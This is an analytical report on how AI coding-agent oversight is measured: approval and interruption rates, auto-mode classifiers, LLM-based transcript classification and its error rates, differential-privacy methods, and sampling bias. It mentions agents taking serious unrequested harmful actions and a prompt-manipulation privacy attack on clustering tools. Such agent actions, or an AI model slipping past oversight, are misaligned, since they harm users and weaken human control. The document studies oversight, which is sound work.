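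Johnston and colleagues report no approval rates, interruption rates or permission settings in their paper's main text. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI monitors rejections and user overrides in production, but they give no override rate, and their usage figures come from inside the company. The volunteers' logs include some sessions from two other coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. But about 69 percent of that data comes from Claude Code, and the overall interruption rate pools all the agents, so that rate isn't evidence about Gemini CLI or Copilot CLI.

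### Human involvement in tool calls and decisions

Anthropic estimated that 73 percent of tool calls by agents on its API had a human involved. Claude read each call in a sample, with its surrounding context, and judged whether a person appeared to be in the loop. By similar judgements, 80 percent of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 0.8 percent of actions were irreversible. The 80 percent does not measure human supervision, because a safeguard could be either a human approval requirement or a technical restriction on what the agent may do.

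Anthropic regards its estimate of human involvement as an upper bound, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Reviews in a customer's own systems would raise the true share, but Anthropic cannot see them. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls.

In a sample of 998,481 calls, about 8,000 (0.8 percent) were irreversible and about 270,000 had no human involved, so all of the irreversible actions could be among those without a human. The combined percentages therefore don't support the conclusion that people supervise most actions and that few of the rest can do lasting harm. A safety case needs the share of irreversible actions with a human involved, which is much closer to the review rate for dangerous actions than either published average is.

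In the study, human involvement was 87 percent for minimal tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's explanations are that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom. The overall share can therefore fall simply because people attempt harder tasks, even if supervision within each group stays the same. For example, involvement would average 83 percent if four fifths of calls were minimal and one fifth highly complex, but 77 percent if they were evenly split.

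The June study used a different measure of human involvement, the share of decisions that people made. It covered interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions concerned details such as which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions but only 20 percent of the execution decisions.

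In the payment test example, the developer made the planning decision by asking for a repair. The danger lay in the agent's execution decision to install a newer version of a library. Claude makes most decisions of this kind, but a person can still supervise them by reading each command carefully before approving it. Because the measure only shows who directs the work, a separate one is needed to show who checks it.

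These shares can also change with the kind of work. Over the seven months, sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent of the total, while those spent operating software, such as deploying or configuring it, rose from 14 to 21 percent. Operating a live system can do more damage than editing a file that someone will review later, so the same division of decisions may have become riskier. Anthropic also left out non-interactive use, in which no one exchanges messages with the agent as it works, although it describes such use as a substantial share of activity.

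### The change of default in August 2026

Auto mode became the default on some plans in August, and Anthropic has since extended that default to others. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code use auto mode by default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and through every cloud provider. Organisations with a special configuration for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode.

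The change altered what the approval rate measures. Under the old default, users answered prompts about ordinary edits and commands. In auto mode, a prompt usually appears because a user's rule requires it, or because the classifier has blocked an action and Claude asks for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. Users now see fewer prompts, and the actions in them are more suspicious, so users could reject a larger share without having become more careful.

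In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues counted 9,280 that stayed within the sandbox and 720 that needed approval to leave it. In manual mode, a person would have had to answer all 720. With Auto-review, another agent approved 713 and denied seven, and Codex found a safer alternative for four of those. Three requests reached a person. An approval rate based on 720 routine requests is not comparable with one based on three unusual ones.

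The people who answer prompts have also changed. Those still in Manual include users who chose it and users whose employer requires it. A single approval rate from Anthropic for late 2026 would mix their routine prompts with the rare prompts of auto mode users, so the 97 percent from August is best treated as the end of the old series. The series for interruptions and turn durations should break at the same date, because users who no longer see prompts have to object in other ways and the agent no longer waits for most approvals.

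Anthropic justified the new default partly with an experiment in which paid testers missed most dangerous commands, and partly with usage data. For the usage data, a model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had already flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. An action counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

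These are shares of *flagged* sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in each mode. If, for example, the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, the rate of detected serious harm would be higher in auto mode, at 72 per million sessions compared with 63 per million in manual mode. The users and their tasks may also differ between modes. The comparison would be more informative if Anthropic had published how often it flagged sessions in each mode.

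A measure that counts actions instead of prompts could remain useful after a change of default. For every 10,000 shell commands, a company could report how many a person approved or rejected at the time, how many ran under a standing permission, and how many a classifier decided. The logs already contain much of this information. Claude Code records the source of each permission decision, and Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a similar distinction for Cowork, the company's agent for general office work. With separate counts for each permission mode and software version, readers could see how much decision-making had shifted from people to the classifier. Anthropic's August announcement does not include such a breakdown.

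## How a language model turns conversations into statistics

Software can time an agent's turns directly from a log, but it cannot count the tool calls that had "a human involved" because no field in the records holds that information. The 73 percent that Anthropic published for its API is the share of tool calls that Claude judged to have a human involved. Anyone who uses such a figure as evidence needs to know how often the model is wrong and whether its errors tend to raise or lower the figure.

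### From transcripts to counts

Anthropic makes these estimates with Anthropic Insights, which it called Clio until 2026. Tamkin and colleagues described the method in 2024, and Anthropic still refers readers to their paper for details.

The tool starts from a random sample. For some studies in 2024, Anthropic sampled conversations directly, giving each the same chance of selection. For others, it sampled individual model outputs and kept the latest one from each conversation, which favours long conversations. This choice could matter a good deal for agents, since long sessions probably include more of the work that people leave running.

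Claude then answers a set of questions, called facets, about each conversation. One facet in the 2024 paper was "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?" The answer could be at most two sentences long and had to leave out names and other proper nouns. For the developer with the failing payment test, the answer might be "The task is to fix a failing test in an online shop." Later steps use only this answer, which omits her approval of the install command and her interruption.

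A smaller model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k groups, or clusters. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. The aim is to make this total small:

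Sum over all answers of (distance from the answer to the centre of its cluster)²

The analyst chooses k, and a larger k produces more and narrower clusters. Anthropic does not publish the values of k it uses, because they would help people who coordinate abuse of Claude keep their numbers too small to form their own cluster.

Next, Claude writes a name and a two-sentence description for each cluster. In 2024 it worked from 50 random answers inside the cluster and the 50 nearest answers outside it, so it could describe what set the cluster apart. The tool drops clusters with too few users or conversations. A model then audits the remaining descriptions and removes any cluster that reveals private information. Analysts receive each cluster's description and the number of conversations in it. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a company can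 afford to do this at scale.

### Clusters, fixed categories and direct measurements

Only open-ended facets require embedding and clustering. If a researcher supplies a list of possible answers, Claude chooses from the list and the tool tallies the choices. Other facets, such as the number of messages a person sent, require no language model because an ordinary program can compute them.

The figures on supervision come from all three methods:

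| Method | Example | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| A program computes the value | How long a turn lasted | The event may not mean what the analyst assumes |
| Claude chooses from fixed categories | Whether a human was involved in a tool call | Claude may choose the wrong category |
| Claude answers freely and the tool groups the answers | Why users interrupted Claude Code | Claude may misread the session, and the groups may be arbitrary |

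The figure of 32 percent for interruptions that supplied missing context or corrections is therefore the size of a cluster. Anthropic staff also merged some closely related clusters by hand and edited their names before publishing the list of reasons. Some findings depend on more than one judgement by the model. For example, Claude estimated both human involvement and task complexity for the comparison in which involvement fell from 87 percent on tasks of minimal complexity to 67 percent on highly complex ones.

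### The accuracy tests of 2024

Tamkin and colleagues checked the tool partly by reading 200 real conversations and comparing them with Claude's summaries. Half the conversations were chosen at random and half had been flagged as potentially harmful. The researchers judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate. They also reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that, on average, about 3 percent of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

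The researchers tested the whole process on 19,476 artificial conversations that they had Claude write on 20 known topics in 15 languages. The tool matched 94 percent to the right topic, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, it matched 84 percent. These conversations were probably easier to sort than real ones, because Claude had written each to fit a single topic.

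The main fault in the summaries is that Claude sometimes left out part of what the user had asked for when a long conversation covered several topics. This is worrying for agent sessions, which contain a lot that a summary could omit. A typical Claude Code session in Anthropic's June 2026 study had about four turns, with around ten actions in each.

All of these tests concerned what a conversation was about. In guidance published in August 2026, Anthropic notes that the 2024 paper did not validate facets in which Claude judges a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, and tells readers not to cite the paper's accuracy figures for such facets. Whether a person was supervising an agent is not a topic either, so the 94 percent can't be used in a safety case as the accuracy of an oversight figure.

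The 2024 paper included one test of a judgement. Claude and human reviewers each rated the 200 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84, which means they put the conversations in a similar order. The correlation would be the same if Claude had rated every conversation one point too high, so it doesn't show that Claude's scores were right.

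### Known errors

Some errors occur when a facet requires a judgement about every conversation, because Claude makes one even when the conversation contains no evidence. In Anthropic's example of a facet about the user's attitude to running, Claude might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers to sit still, and record that she dislikes running. A facet about how closely each user supervised an agent could produce equally baseless answers for sessions with only two messages.

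The remedy is an option such as "not inferable", which Anthropic offered for every classification in its February study. This creates a smaller problem, because it makes percentages ambiguous. If Claude classifies 73 of 100 calls as involving a human, 17 as not involving one and ten as "not inferable", then human involvement is 73 percent of all calls but 81 percent of those it could classify. Researchers need to state which percentage they are publishing.

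Cluster descriptions also tend to make behaviour sound worse than it was. In its guidance, Anthropic gives the examples of legal guidance described as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without hedging described as "overconfidence". This happens partly because, in the prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that names describing harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". Anthropic accepted more false alarms to find real abuse. A cluster called "users approve dangerous commands unread" might therefore consist mostly of people who quickly approved harmless commands.

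One of the riskiest clusters in the February study was named for the secret theft of API keys, the credentials that give a program access to a service. Anthropic believes many of the apparent thefts were security evaluations, but Claude could not tell a test from an attack from single tool calls alone. The company advises against using cluster names to estimate how common a harm is.

Cluster sizes are also unreliable. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, because small changes in how Claude words its answers can split one topic in two or merge several. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, span several topics. Among the reasons for interrupting Claude Code, chance differences in grouping probably don't explain the gap between 32 percent for missing context and 17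 percent for a slow or excessive agent, but they could easily explain the gap between 7 percent who wanted to take the next step themselves and 5 percent who changed the requirements. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is.

Even with fixed categories, the results depend on how the question is worded, and a question that works on one set of conversations can fail on another. Before outside researchers used Claude data in the 2026 pilot, they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic reports that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic also removed one facet from a group's results after concluding that a badly worded prompt had probably distorted the descriptions.

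### Why the errors are hard to find

In ordinary research with the tool, Anthropic's privacy rules prevent researchers from checking a doubtful category by reading a sample of its conversations. The 2024 tests were possible because a few employees are allowed to access conversations for limited purposes, such as auditing safety systems.

Wrong answers are hard to detect from the output because they produce descriptions that read as well as those based on right answers. In the running example, the model that names the clusters receives only the answer that the user dislikes running, along with similar answers, and not the original request for book recommendations. It will then write a clear and confident description of people who dislike running.

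Anthropic's researchers deal with this by rewording their questions many times over several weeks. They can also compare Claude's answers with data the software recorded automatically. In the June study, telemetry showed code changes in more than 90 percent of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code. This is good evidence for the label, but it is little help in judging the finding that people made 70 percent of the planning decisions, because telemetry doesn't record who made a decision.

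### Human involvement where there was none

Claude sometimes reported that a human was involved when none was, which is the most important error for a claim about oversight. Anthropic's staff found this when they checked some of Claude's judgements about API tool calls by hand. When Claude answered that no human was involved, it was nearly always right. Anthropic attributes the false reports of human involvement to the many transcripts that contain the words of a person who is not steering the agent. For example, if an agent screens product reviews for abuse, every request includes text by a human who may not know that the agent exists.

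Because of these errors, Anthropic describes some of its figures as upper bounds, but its footnotes are not entirely consistent. In one footnote, Anthropic describes the 87 percent figure for minimal-complexity tasks and the 67 percent figure for highly complex tasks as upper bounds on human involvement. Another footnote covers the 80 percent of calls with a safeguard and the 73 percent with a human involved. There Anthropic writes that Claude "often" overestimated human involvement and gives 80 percent as the upper bound on calls with direct human oversight.

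Neither footnote mentions the 73 percent figure. The 80 percent figure is an odd bound on human oversight because it includes purely technical safeguards. The reason Anthropic gives applies directly to the 73 percent figure, so it makes sense to treat that figure as an upper bound on the human involvement that Claude could see.

How far the true share lies below 73 percent depends on two error rates. Let s be the true-positive rate, the share of calls with a human that Claude labels correctly. Let f be the false-positive rate, the share of calls without a human that Claude labels as having one. If p is the true share of calls with a human, then:

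observed = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same formula for imperfect medical tests. The table applies it to an observed share of 73 percent, with s = 0.98. The error rates are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic.

| False-positive rate f | True share p | Share of "human involved" answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
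| 0.05 | 73 percent | 2 percent |
| 0.2 | 68 percent | 9 percent |
| 0.4 | 57 percent | 24 percent |

In every row, about 95 percent of the "no human" answers would be correct, which fits Anthropic's finding about those answers. When s is 0.98 and f is 0.05, Claude misses roughly as many humans as it reports where there are none. At that value of s, 73 percent is therefore an upper bound only if f is higher than about 0.05, as Anthropic's word "often" suggests it is.

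With 998,481 independent calls, the margin of sampling error on 73 percent would be less than a tenth of a percentage point. An f of 0.4 would put the figure 16 points too high, and a larger sample would not reduce that error.

Misclassification also distorts comparisons. If s is 0.98 and f is 0.2 for all tasks, the published shares of 87 percent for minimal tasks and 67 percent for highly complex ones become 86 and 60 percent, so the real gap is wider than the published one. But f may differ between kinds of work, and is probably higher for agents that process people's messages than for agents that write code. If f were 0.4 for minimal tasks and 0.1 for highly complex ones, the corrected shares would be 81 and 65 percent, and the real gap would be narrower.

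A trend can appear even when nobody has changed how they supervise. Suppose people are involved in 60 percent of calls in each of two years, but the company switches to a better classifier after the first, cutting f from 0.4 to 0.2. The published figure would drop from 75 to 67 percent. To avoid this, a company can run the old and new classifiers on the same sample and publish both results.

Classification errors distort estimates of rare events the most. Claude classed 0.8 percent of the sampled calls, or about 8,000, as irreversible. If it correctly labelled 90 percent of the irreversible calls and wrongly flagged only one in 200 of the others, about 5,000 of those 8,000 would actually be reversible. The same error rate would hardly affect a figure of 73 percent. An analyst who looked for unsupervised irreversible calls in these data would combine errors in classifying supervision with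 errors in classifying reversibility.

### What validation would suffice

The correction is only as accurate as the values of s and f, which researchers can measure by having people label a sample of conversations they are allowed to read. Anthropic did this for another subject in its *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), in which three raters labelled 100 conversations from users who had opted in to share them, for instance by submitting feedback. The raters first worked through 11 conversations and settled their disagreements. Their labels matched Claude's in 84.3 percent of cases for the type of conversation, 89.8 percent for whether Claude had pushed back against the user, and 93.9 percent for whether the user mainly wanted content written.

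Whether Claude pushed back is a question about behaviour, so Anthropic has validated at least one behavioural facet since the 2024 paper. But that result doesn't show that other facets are accurate, and each needs its own test on the kind of data to which the company will apply it. In the same appendix, Anthropic tested its classifier for emotional tone on three public datasets, and accuracy ranged from 92.4 percent on film reviews to 67.6 percent on tweets, where the classifier had to separate three categories instead of two.

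An agreement rate is also not enough to make the correction. If 60 percent of calls involve a human and s is 0.98, Claude could agree with the raters 84 percent of the time while reporting a human in 37 percent of the calls that had none. A classifier this biased would meet Anthropic's 2025 standard, which was agreement above 80 percent. Companies should therefore publish s and f separately for each facet, along with the definition the raters used and the number of items they labelled.

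That number can be fairly modest. If raters examined 100 calls without a human and found an f of 0.2, the uncertainty in f alone would leave the true share between 64 and 71 percent. With 400 calls, the range would shrink to between 66 and 69 percent. If roughly a third of calls have no human involved, finding 400 would require labelling about 1,250. The sample should include enough calls of each important kind to show whether f differs between them. People who send feedback may not be typical users, and for API traffic the customer's business would have to consent, so a company would need to recruit some participants deliberately.

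Anthropic cautions that whole coding sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. Raters could instead label short stretches, such as the moments around one command. The people who ran the sessions could also answer some of the questions, because they know whether they were watching the agent.

A second model could check far more sessions than people can. In the June study, Anthropic's classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on "the majority of sessions", which could mean anything above half. When two models disagree, at least one must be wrong, so raters can concentrate on those sessions if they have permission to read them. Agreement is weaker evidence because both models might make the same mistake, such as treating a product review as a supervisor's instruction. Models from the same company are especially likely to share such errors, so the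 second model should come from another developer. If its weights are public, Anthropic could run it on its own servers without sending any transcripts to a competitor.

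## What privacy protection removes from the evidence

Even if Claude classified every session correctly, outsiders would not see the full results, because providers remove or blur some of them to protect users. Heuristic protections are rules, such as withholding small groups, that usually prevent leaks but are not proven to. Differential privacy adds random noise to the results, which puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change them. Both make it harder to learn about rare, poorly supervised work, which matters most for a safety case.

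### Small groups and manual review

Anthropic Insights uses several heuristic protections, including leaving out names and dropping clusters with too few accounts or conversations. Its automated audit rates each description on a 1-to-5 privacy scale and removes any that score 1 or 2. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to publish alone, so a published cluster can combine unrelated activities. In the 2026 pilot with outside researchers, staff read every cluster description before releasing it.

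Anthropic's manual review removed little, but the removals were not random. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was one of the outside groups and studied about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. Anthropic altered or removed 1.8 percent of METR's open-ended clusters, and the affected clusters held about 3 percent of the conversations. Among descriptions of misuse, Anthropic withheld only those that revealed how users got around its safeguards. It told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why, so they knew how much was missing.

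Minimum group sizes remove a much larger share of categories than of conversations. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted unique strings, such as fake email addresses, in synthetic conversations and checked whether they appeared in cluster summaries. When the summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters with planted strings leaked at least one. A minimum size of 25, combined with a filter for personal details, stopped every leak. The filter also looked for the format of the planted strings, which makes this result less impressive. The minimum size removed 22 of 54 clusters, but these held only about 7 percent of the planted strings, and so probably a similar share of the conversations.

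Losing a small share of the data hardly changes an average. Suppose 3 percent of agents' actions come from deployments too small to publish. People supervise 20 percent of the actions there and 75 percent everywhere else. The published rate is 75 percent, while the true rate is:

0.97 × 75 + 0.03 × 20 = 73.35 percent

The average changes by less than two points, but readers don't learn that four out of five actions in one group are unsupervised.

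The gap is more serious if dangerous actions are concentrated in the small deployments. If half of all dangerous actions occur there, people review only 47.5 percent of dangerous actions. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the dangerous actions they review, about six in ten go through, compared with the four in ten a reader would expect from the published rate.

Requiring a minimum number of accounts in each cluster can also hide large deployments. One company's agent might make a million tool calls through a single API account. If no other customer does similar work, the agent's cluster contains one account and falls below the minimum.

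Privacy protection removes the most evidence from detailed breakdowns. In Anthropic's February study, 27 percent of the tool calls in the whole sample had no human involved. If the same share applied to the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls, about 2,160 of those would have had no human involved. Dividing them evenly among 50 kinds of deployment would leave about 43 in each, and a minimum group size of 50 would remove them all.

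A provider can limit this loss of evidence by calculating totals before it removes small groups and by publishing one combined figure for those groups. In the example, it would report that people supervised 20 percent of actions in the smallest deployments. Even when a provider doesn't publish such a figure, readers can sometimes work it out by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, 70 percent of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 percent show medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic treats such an inference as a privacy harm only if it exposes something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation, which a combined figure covering thousands of deployments is unlikely to do.

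### Attacks on the heuristic protections

Heuristic privacy protections can also fail. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests an attack on a local copy of Clio, using synthetic medical conversations as targets. The attacker knows a few facts about a target, such as age, gender and one symptom, and plants conversations designed to join the same cluster as the target's. The planted text also manipulates the models so that the cluster's description reveals the target's illness.

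The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65 percent of the targeted conversations, and its answers were nearly always right. The 65 percent rate was for a version of the tool that used Qwen models and analysed about 1,000 conversations. With Claude models, the same attack succeeded for 17 percent of targets. Among 100,000 conversations, it succeeded for only 2 percent, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. Anthropic's studies use even larger samples, so the rate in practice would probably be lower, but a privacy promise is supposed to hold for every user. In one set of tests, the automated privacy check flagged none of the 163 clusters from which the attack had extracted an illness.

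Anthropic's published threat model describes the attackers its data releases should withstand. It assumes a competent outsider who knows how the tool works, has access to the most capable AI models and can consult any public source. This outsider should not be able to single out a person in the data, match the data to information about that person held elsewhere, or infer something specific about them. Narrowing a cluster to twenty real people may count as a successful attack if the subject is sensitive. Anthropic's example of a sensitive subject is wanting advice on ending a relationship, as opposed to liking swimming.

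The AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London spent two weeks testing the clusters from the pilot against this threat model and could not reidentify any users. It did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the description repeated distinctive phrases from the project's text. Anthropic did not consider this a violation but plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially in response. The change will make future releases safer but will also remove more small deployments from them.

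Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit does not rule out their attack, because the auditors received finished clusters and could not plant conversations in the sample. Anthropic had separately judged planted conversations impractical, because an outsider would not know a study's question or dates in advance, and the conversations would have to survive random sampling, form a tight cluster and pass review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could have that information, and that malicious actors reportedly already hold very large numbers of conversations with Claude. The audit supports the narrower conclusion that published clusters did not expose users to someone who only reads the clusters.

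Planted conversations could also distort the statistics without exposing anybody. Anthropic calls this a research integrity problem and considers it equally impractical. That seems right for overall figures, because somebody would have to produce almost 4 percent of all tool calls to raise a supervision rate from 73 to 74 percent. Small clusters are easier to influence. If a study samples one session in 400, 24,000 planted sessions would put about 60 in the sample, which could be enough to create a cluster that reflects no real use.

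### Differential privacy and Urania

Differential privacy does not depend on how well a model removes personal details or on what an attacker already knows. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one has an extra conversation. A method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much one conversation can change the likelihood of any result, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. A second number, δ (delta), is a small allowance for exceptions to this limit, such as one in 100,000. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, including a conversation can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely, so the result reveals almost nothing about whether that conversation was in the data. When ε is 1 the factor is 2.7, and when ε is 10 it is about 22,000,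 which guarantees very little.

Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* explains two properties that let a long process be built from private steps. Anything computed from a private result alone is just as private as that result, and when several steps use the same data, their privacy budgets add up.

Google's Urania applies these rules to the kind of analysis that Clio performs. As Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe it, the process has five steps:

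1. As in Clio, models turn each conversation into a short summary and then an embedding.
2. A differentially private version of k-means produces cluster centres. Each conversation joins the nearest centre, but this assignment stays inside the system.
3. The program adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold.
4. A language model reads a sample of each remaining cluster's summaries and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. The program adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords.
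5. A language model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

The model in the last step receives no conversations, so it cannot repeat a private detail from one. The total ε is the sum of the privacy budgets for the centres, the sizes and the keyword counts, plus the budget for compiling the keyword list if that list comes from the same conversations.

Liu and colleagues used a public collection of chatbot conversations to compare Urania with their own simplified version of Clio. At the weakest privacy setting, Urania produced about 3,700 clusters and covered 72 percent of the topics that the simplified Clio found, compared with about 300 clusters and 8 percent at the strongest. Without noise, coverage was 91 percent, so the noise caused most of the loss. Even the strongest setting had a total ε of about 5, which allows one record to change the probability of a result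 by a factor of nearly 150.

Much of the damage occurs in the clustering step, because a small privacy budget leaves many cluster centres far from any conversations. *CALLIOPE* (2026), a later method from several of the same researchers, does not use embeddings.

A language model that compared the two tools' descriptions preferred Urania's 62 to 70 percent of the time, but it may have favored broad wording. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A study of oversight would lose detail in the same way if the keyword list had no term for auto-approve.

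Tests of the privacy benefit gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues built a detector to determine whether one sensitive conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, a small difference. The stronger attack by Annamalai and colleagues showed a larger difference. With Claude models, every confident answer it extracted from Clio was right, compared with 48 percent from Urania at an ε of 25 and 65 percent at an ε of 50. Kairouz co-wrote both papers and so has an interest in Urania's success.

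Google has since used Urania on real conversations. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Gemini. They kept the total ε at or below 0.04 and excluded clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. An ε this small is feasible partly because they analysed a random sample, which gives each conversation some protection because it probably wasn't selected. If each conversation has a 1 percent chance of selection, for example, noise set for an ε of 1.6 within the sample gives an overall ε of about 0.04.

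Tucker-Ray and colleagues describe their results as directional and "not necessarily precise". The noise added for differential privacy prevented exact comparisons of measures such as the number of words per conversation. The researchers also could not check the model's classifications by reading conversations, a problem that also affects Anthropic Insights and that differential privacy does not solve.

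### The cost in accuracy

The simplest way to make a count differentially private is to add Laplace noise, a random number that is usually close to zero but occasionally large. Its scale is the sensitivity divided by ε, where the sensitivity is the most that one protected unit can change the count. Adding or removing one session changes a count of sessions by at most 1, so:

Standard deviation of the noise = √2 × 1 / ε

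The noise is about 1.4 sessions at an ε of 1 and about 14 at an ε of 0.1, whatever the size of the group. The table converts the noise to percentage points and compares it with sampling error, for groups of known size in which people supervise 75 percent of sessions.

| Sessions in the group | Noise at ε = 1 | Noise at ε = 0.1 | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.4 points | 24 points | 5.6 points |
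| 1,000 | 0.14 points | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00014 points | 0.0014 points | 0.04 points |

The noise added by differential privacy is negligible for a million sessions. But with a group of 60 and an ε of 0.1, a true rate of 75 percent could easily be reported as 51 or 99 percent, so a reader couldn't tell a well-supervised deployment from a mediocre one.

The budget also has to cover everything the provider publishes. If it releases 20 figures about the same sessions with a total ε of 1, each gets 0.05, and the standard deviation of the noise rises to 28 sessions. Breaking one figure down by permission mode uses no more of the budget if each session belongs to only one mode, because each session then affects only one of the counts.

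Adding noise has an advantage over withholding groups below a minimum size, because a reader can calculate the margin of error if the provider publishes ε and the method. Withholding groups can bias a figure by an unknown amount. Urania's figures can also have this bias, since it drops clusters whose noisy size is too small.

### Protecting a person instead of a session

Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation separately. Google Research's post describes ε as limiting the influence of "any single user's contributions", which is true of Urania only if each user has one conversation in the data. For someone with 50 conversations, an ε of 0.1 per conversation can add up to 5. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work.

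A regular user of a coding agent may have hundreds of sessions. To protect all of them at once, the noise must be large enough to hide the most that one user could contribute. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) limits each user's total contribution to B and scales down anything above it. The sensitivity then rises from 1 to B, and the standard deviation of the noise becomes √2 × B / ε. With a limit of 50 sessions and an ε of 1, the standard deviation is about 71 sessions, more than the whole group of 60.

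A low limit on the sessions counted per person keeps the noise small but reduces the influence of heavy users, who may supervise differently. For example, if 900 people have ten sessions each and use full auto-approve in 20 percent of them, and 100 people have 750 sessions each and use it in 40 percent, the rate across all 84,000 sessions is 38 percent. If the provider counts at most ten sessions per person, chosen at random, the rate drops to 22 percent. At an ε of 1, the noise would be 0.14 points with that limit and 1.3 points with a limit of 750. The higher limit is better here because 1.3 points of noise distort the result much less than a 16-point bias.

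Protecting business customers is harder still. If one customer may contribute up to 100,000 calls to a sample of a million, the noise in even the overall rate has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points at an ε of 1.

A provider making an oversight claim can avoid many of these losses by choosing a few questions in advance. Clusters from Urania and Anthropic Insights can differ from one analysis to the next, so Razeghi defines the concepts beforehand from public or separate data and releases noisy totals for them. *SHIP* (2026) also produces structured private results, as tables. Google already combines structured summaries with differentially private counts to learn what people record in its Recorder app, according to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*.

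A provider of coding agents could publish a dozen such counts, including the number of sessions in which a person approved an irreversible action. If the provider divided a total ε of 1 equally among the counts, and 8,000 sessions contained an irreversible action, the noise in the approval rate for those sessions would be about 0.2 percentage points. Protecting users who contribute up to ten sessions each would raise the noise to about 2 points, still small enough to distinguish an approval rate of 75 percent from one of 60 percent.

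## Who is in the data and who is missing

A provider that adds noise to a figure for privacy can calculate how far the noise is likely to move it. But if people supervise agents differently in sessions missing from the sample, the published rate will be wrong, and the provider can't calculate from its data by how much. Statisticians call this a selection effect, an error that arises because the people in the data differ from those outside it.

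### From all agent use to a sample

In the 2026 pilot, METR studied roughly 250,000 Claude Code conversations from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic excluded customers on Team and Enterprise plans and those who use the API. All the conversations dated from a fixed window in April and May 2026, chosen so that METR could compare usage before and after the release of a Claude model.

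The developer with the failing payment test would probably be missing from this sample. If her employer pays for a Team plan, her session was never eligible. If she uses a personal Pro subscription, her session's eligibility depended on a consent setting she may have chosen months earlier.

The table lists the main filters that determine which agent use is counted in a published figure. "Too high" means the published supervision rate would exceed the true one. The directions of error are informed guesses.

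| Filter | What drops out | Likely effect on the published rate |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | Agents that run on other companies' models | Unknown |
| One product | For Claude Code, most work outside software development | Too high, if other work is harder to check |
| Plan type | Companies on Team and Enterprise plans or the API | Unknown, since companies may require reviews but also run agents unattended |
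| Consent to data use | People who decline to share their conversations | Too low, if wary people also watch their agents more closely |
| Zero-retention contracts | Organisations with confidential work | Too low, if they also have strict review rules |
| Data held by the customer | Banks and other regulated companies | Too low, for the same reason |
| Telemetry switched off | People who disable metrics, and most customers of the large cloud services | Unknown |
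| Time window | Use before and after the study | Too high for today, if the window predates auto mode as the default |

Anthropic's reason for the guess about products is that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it, compare versions and review it before release. In law or medicine, checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it.

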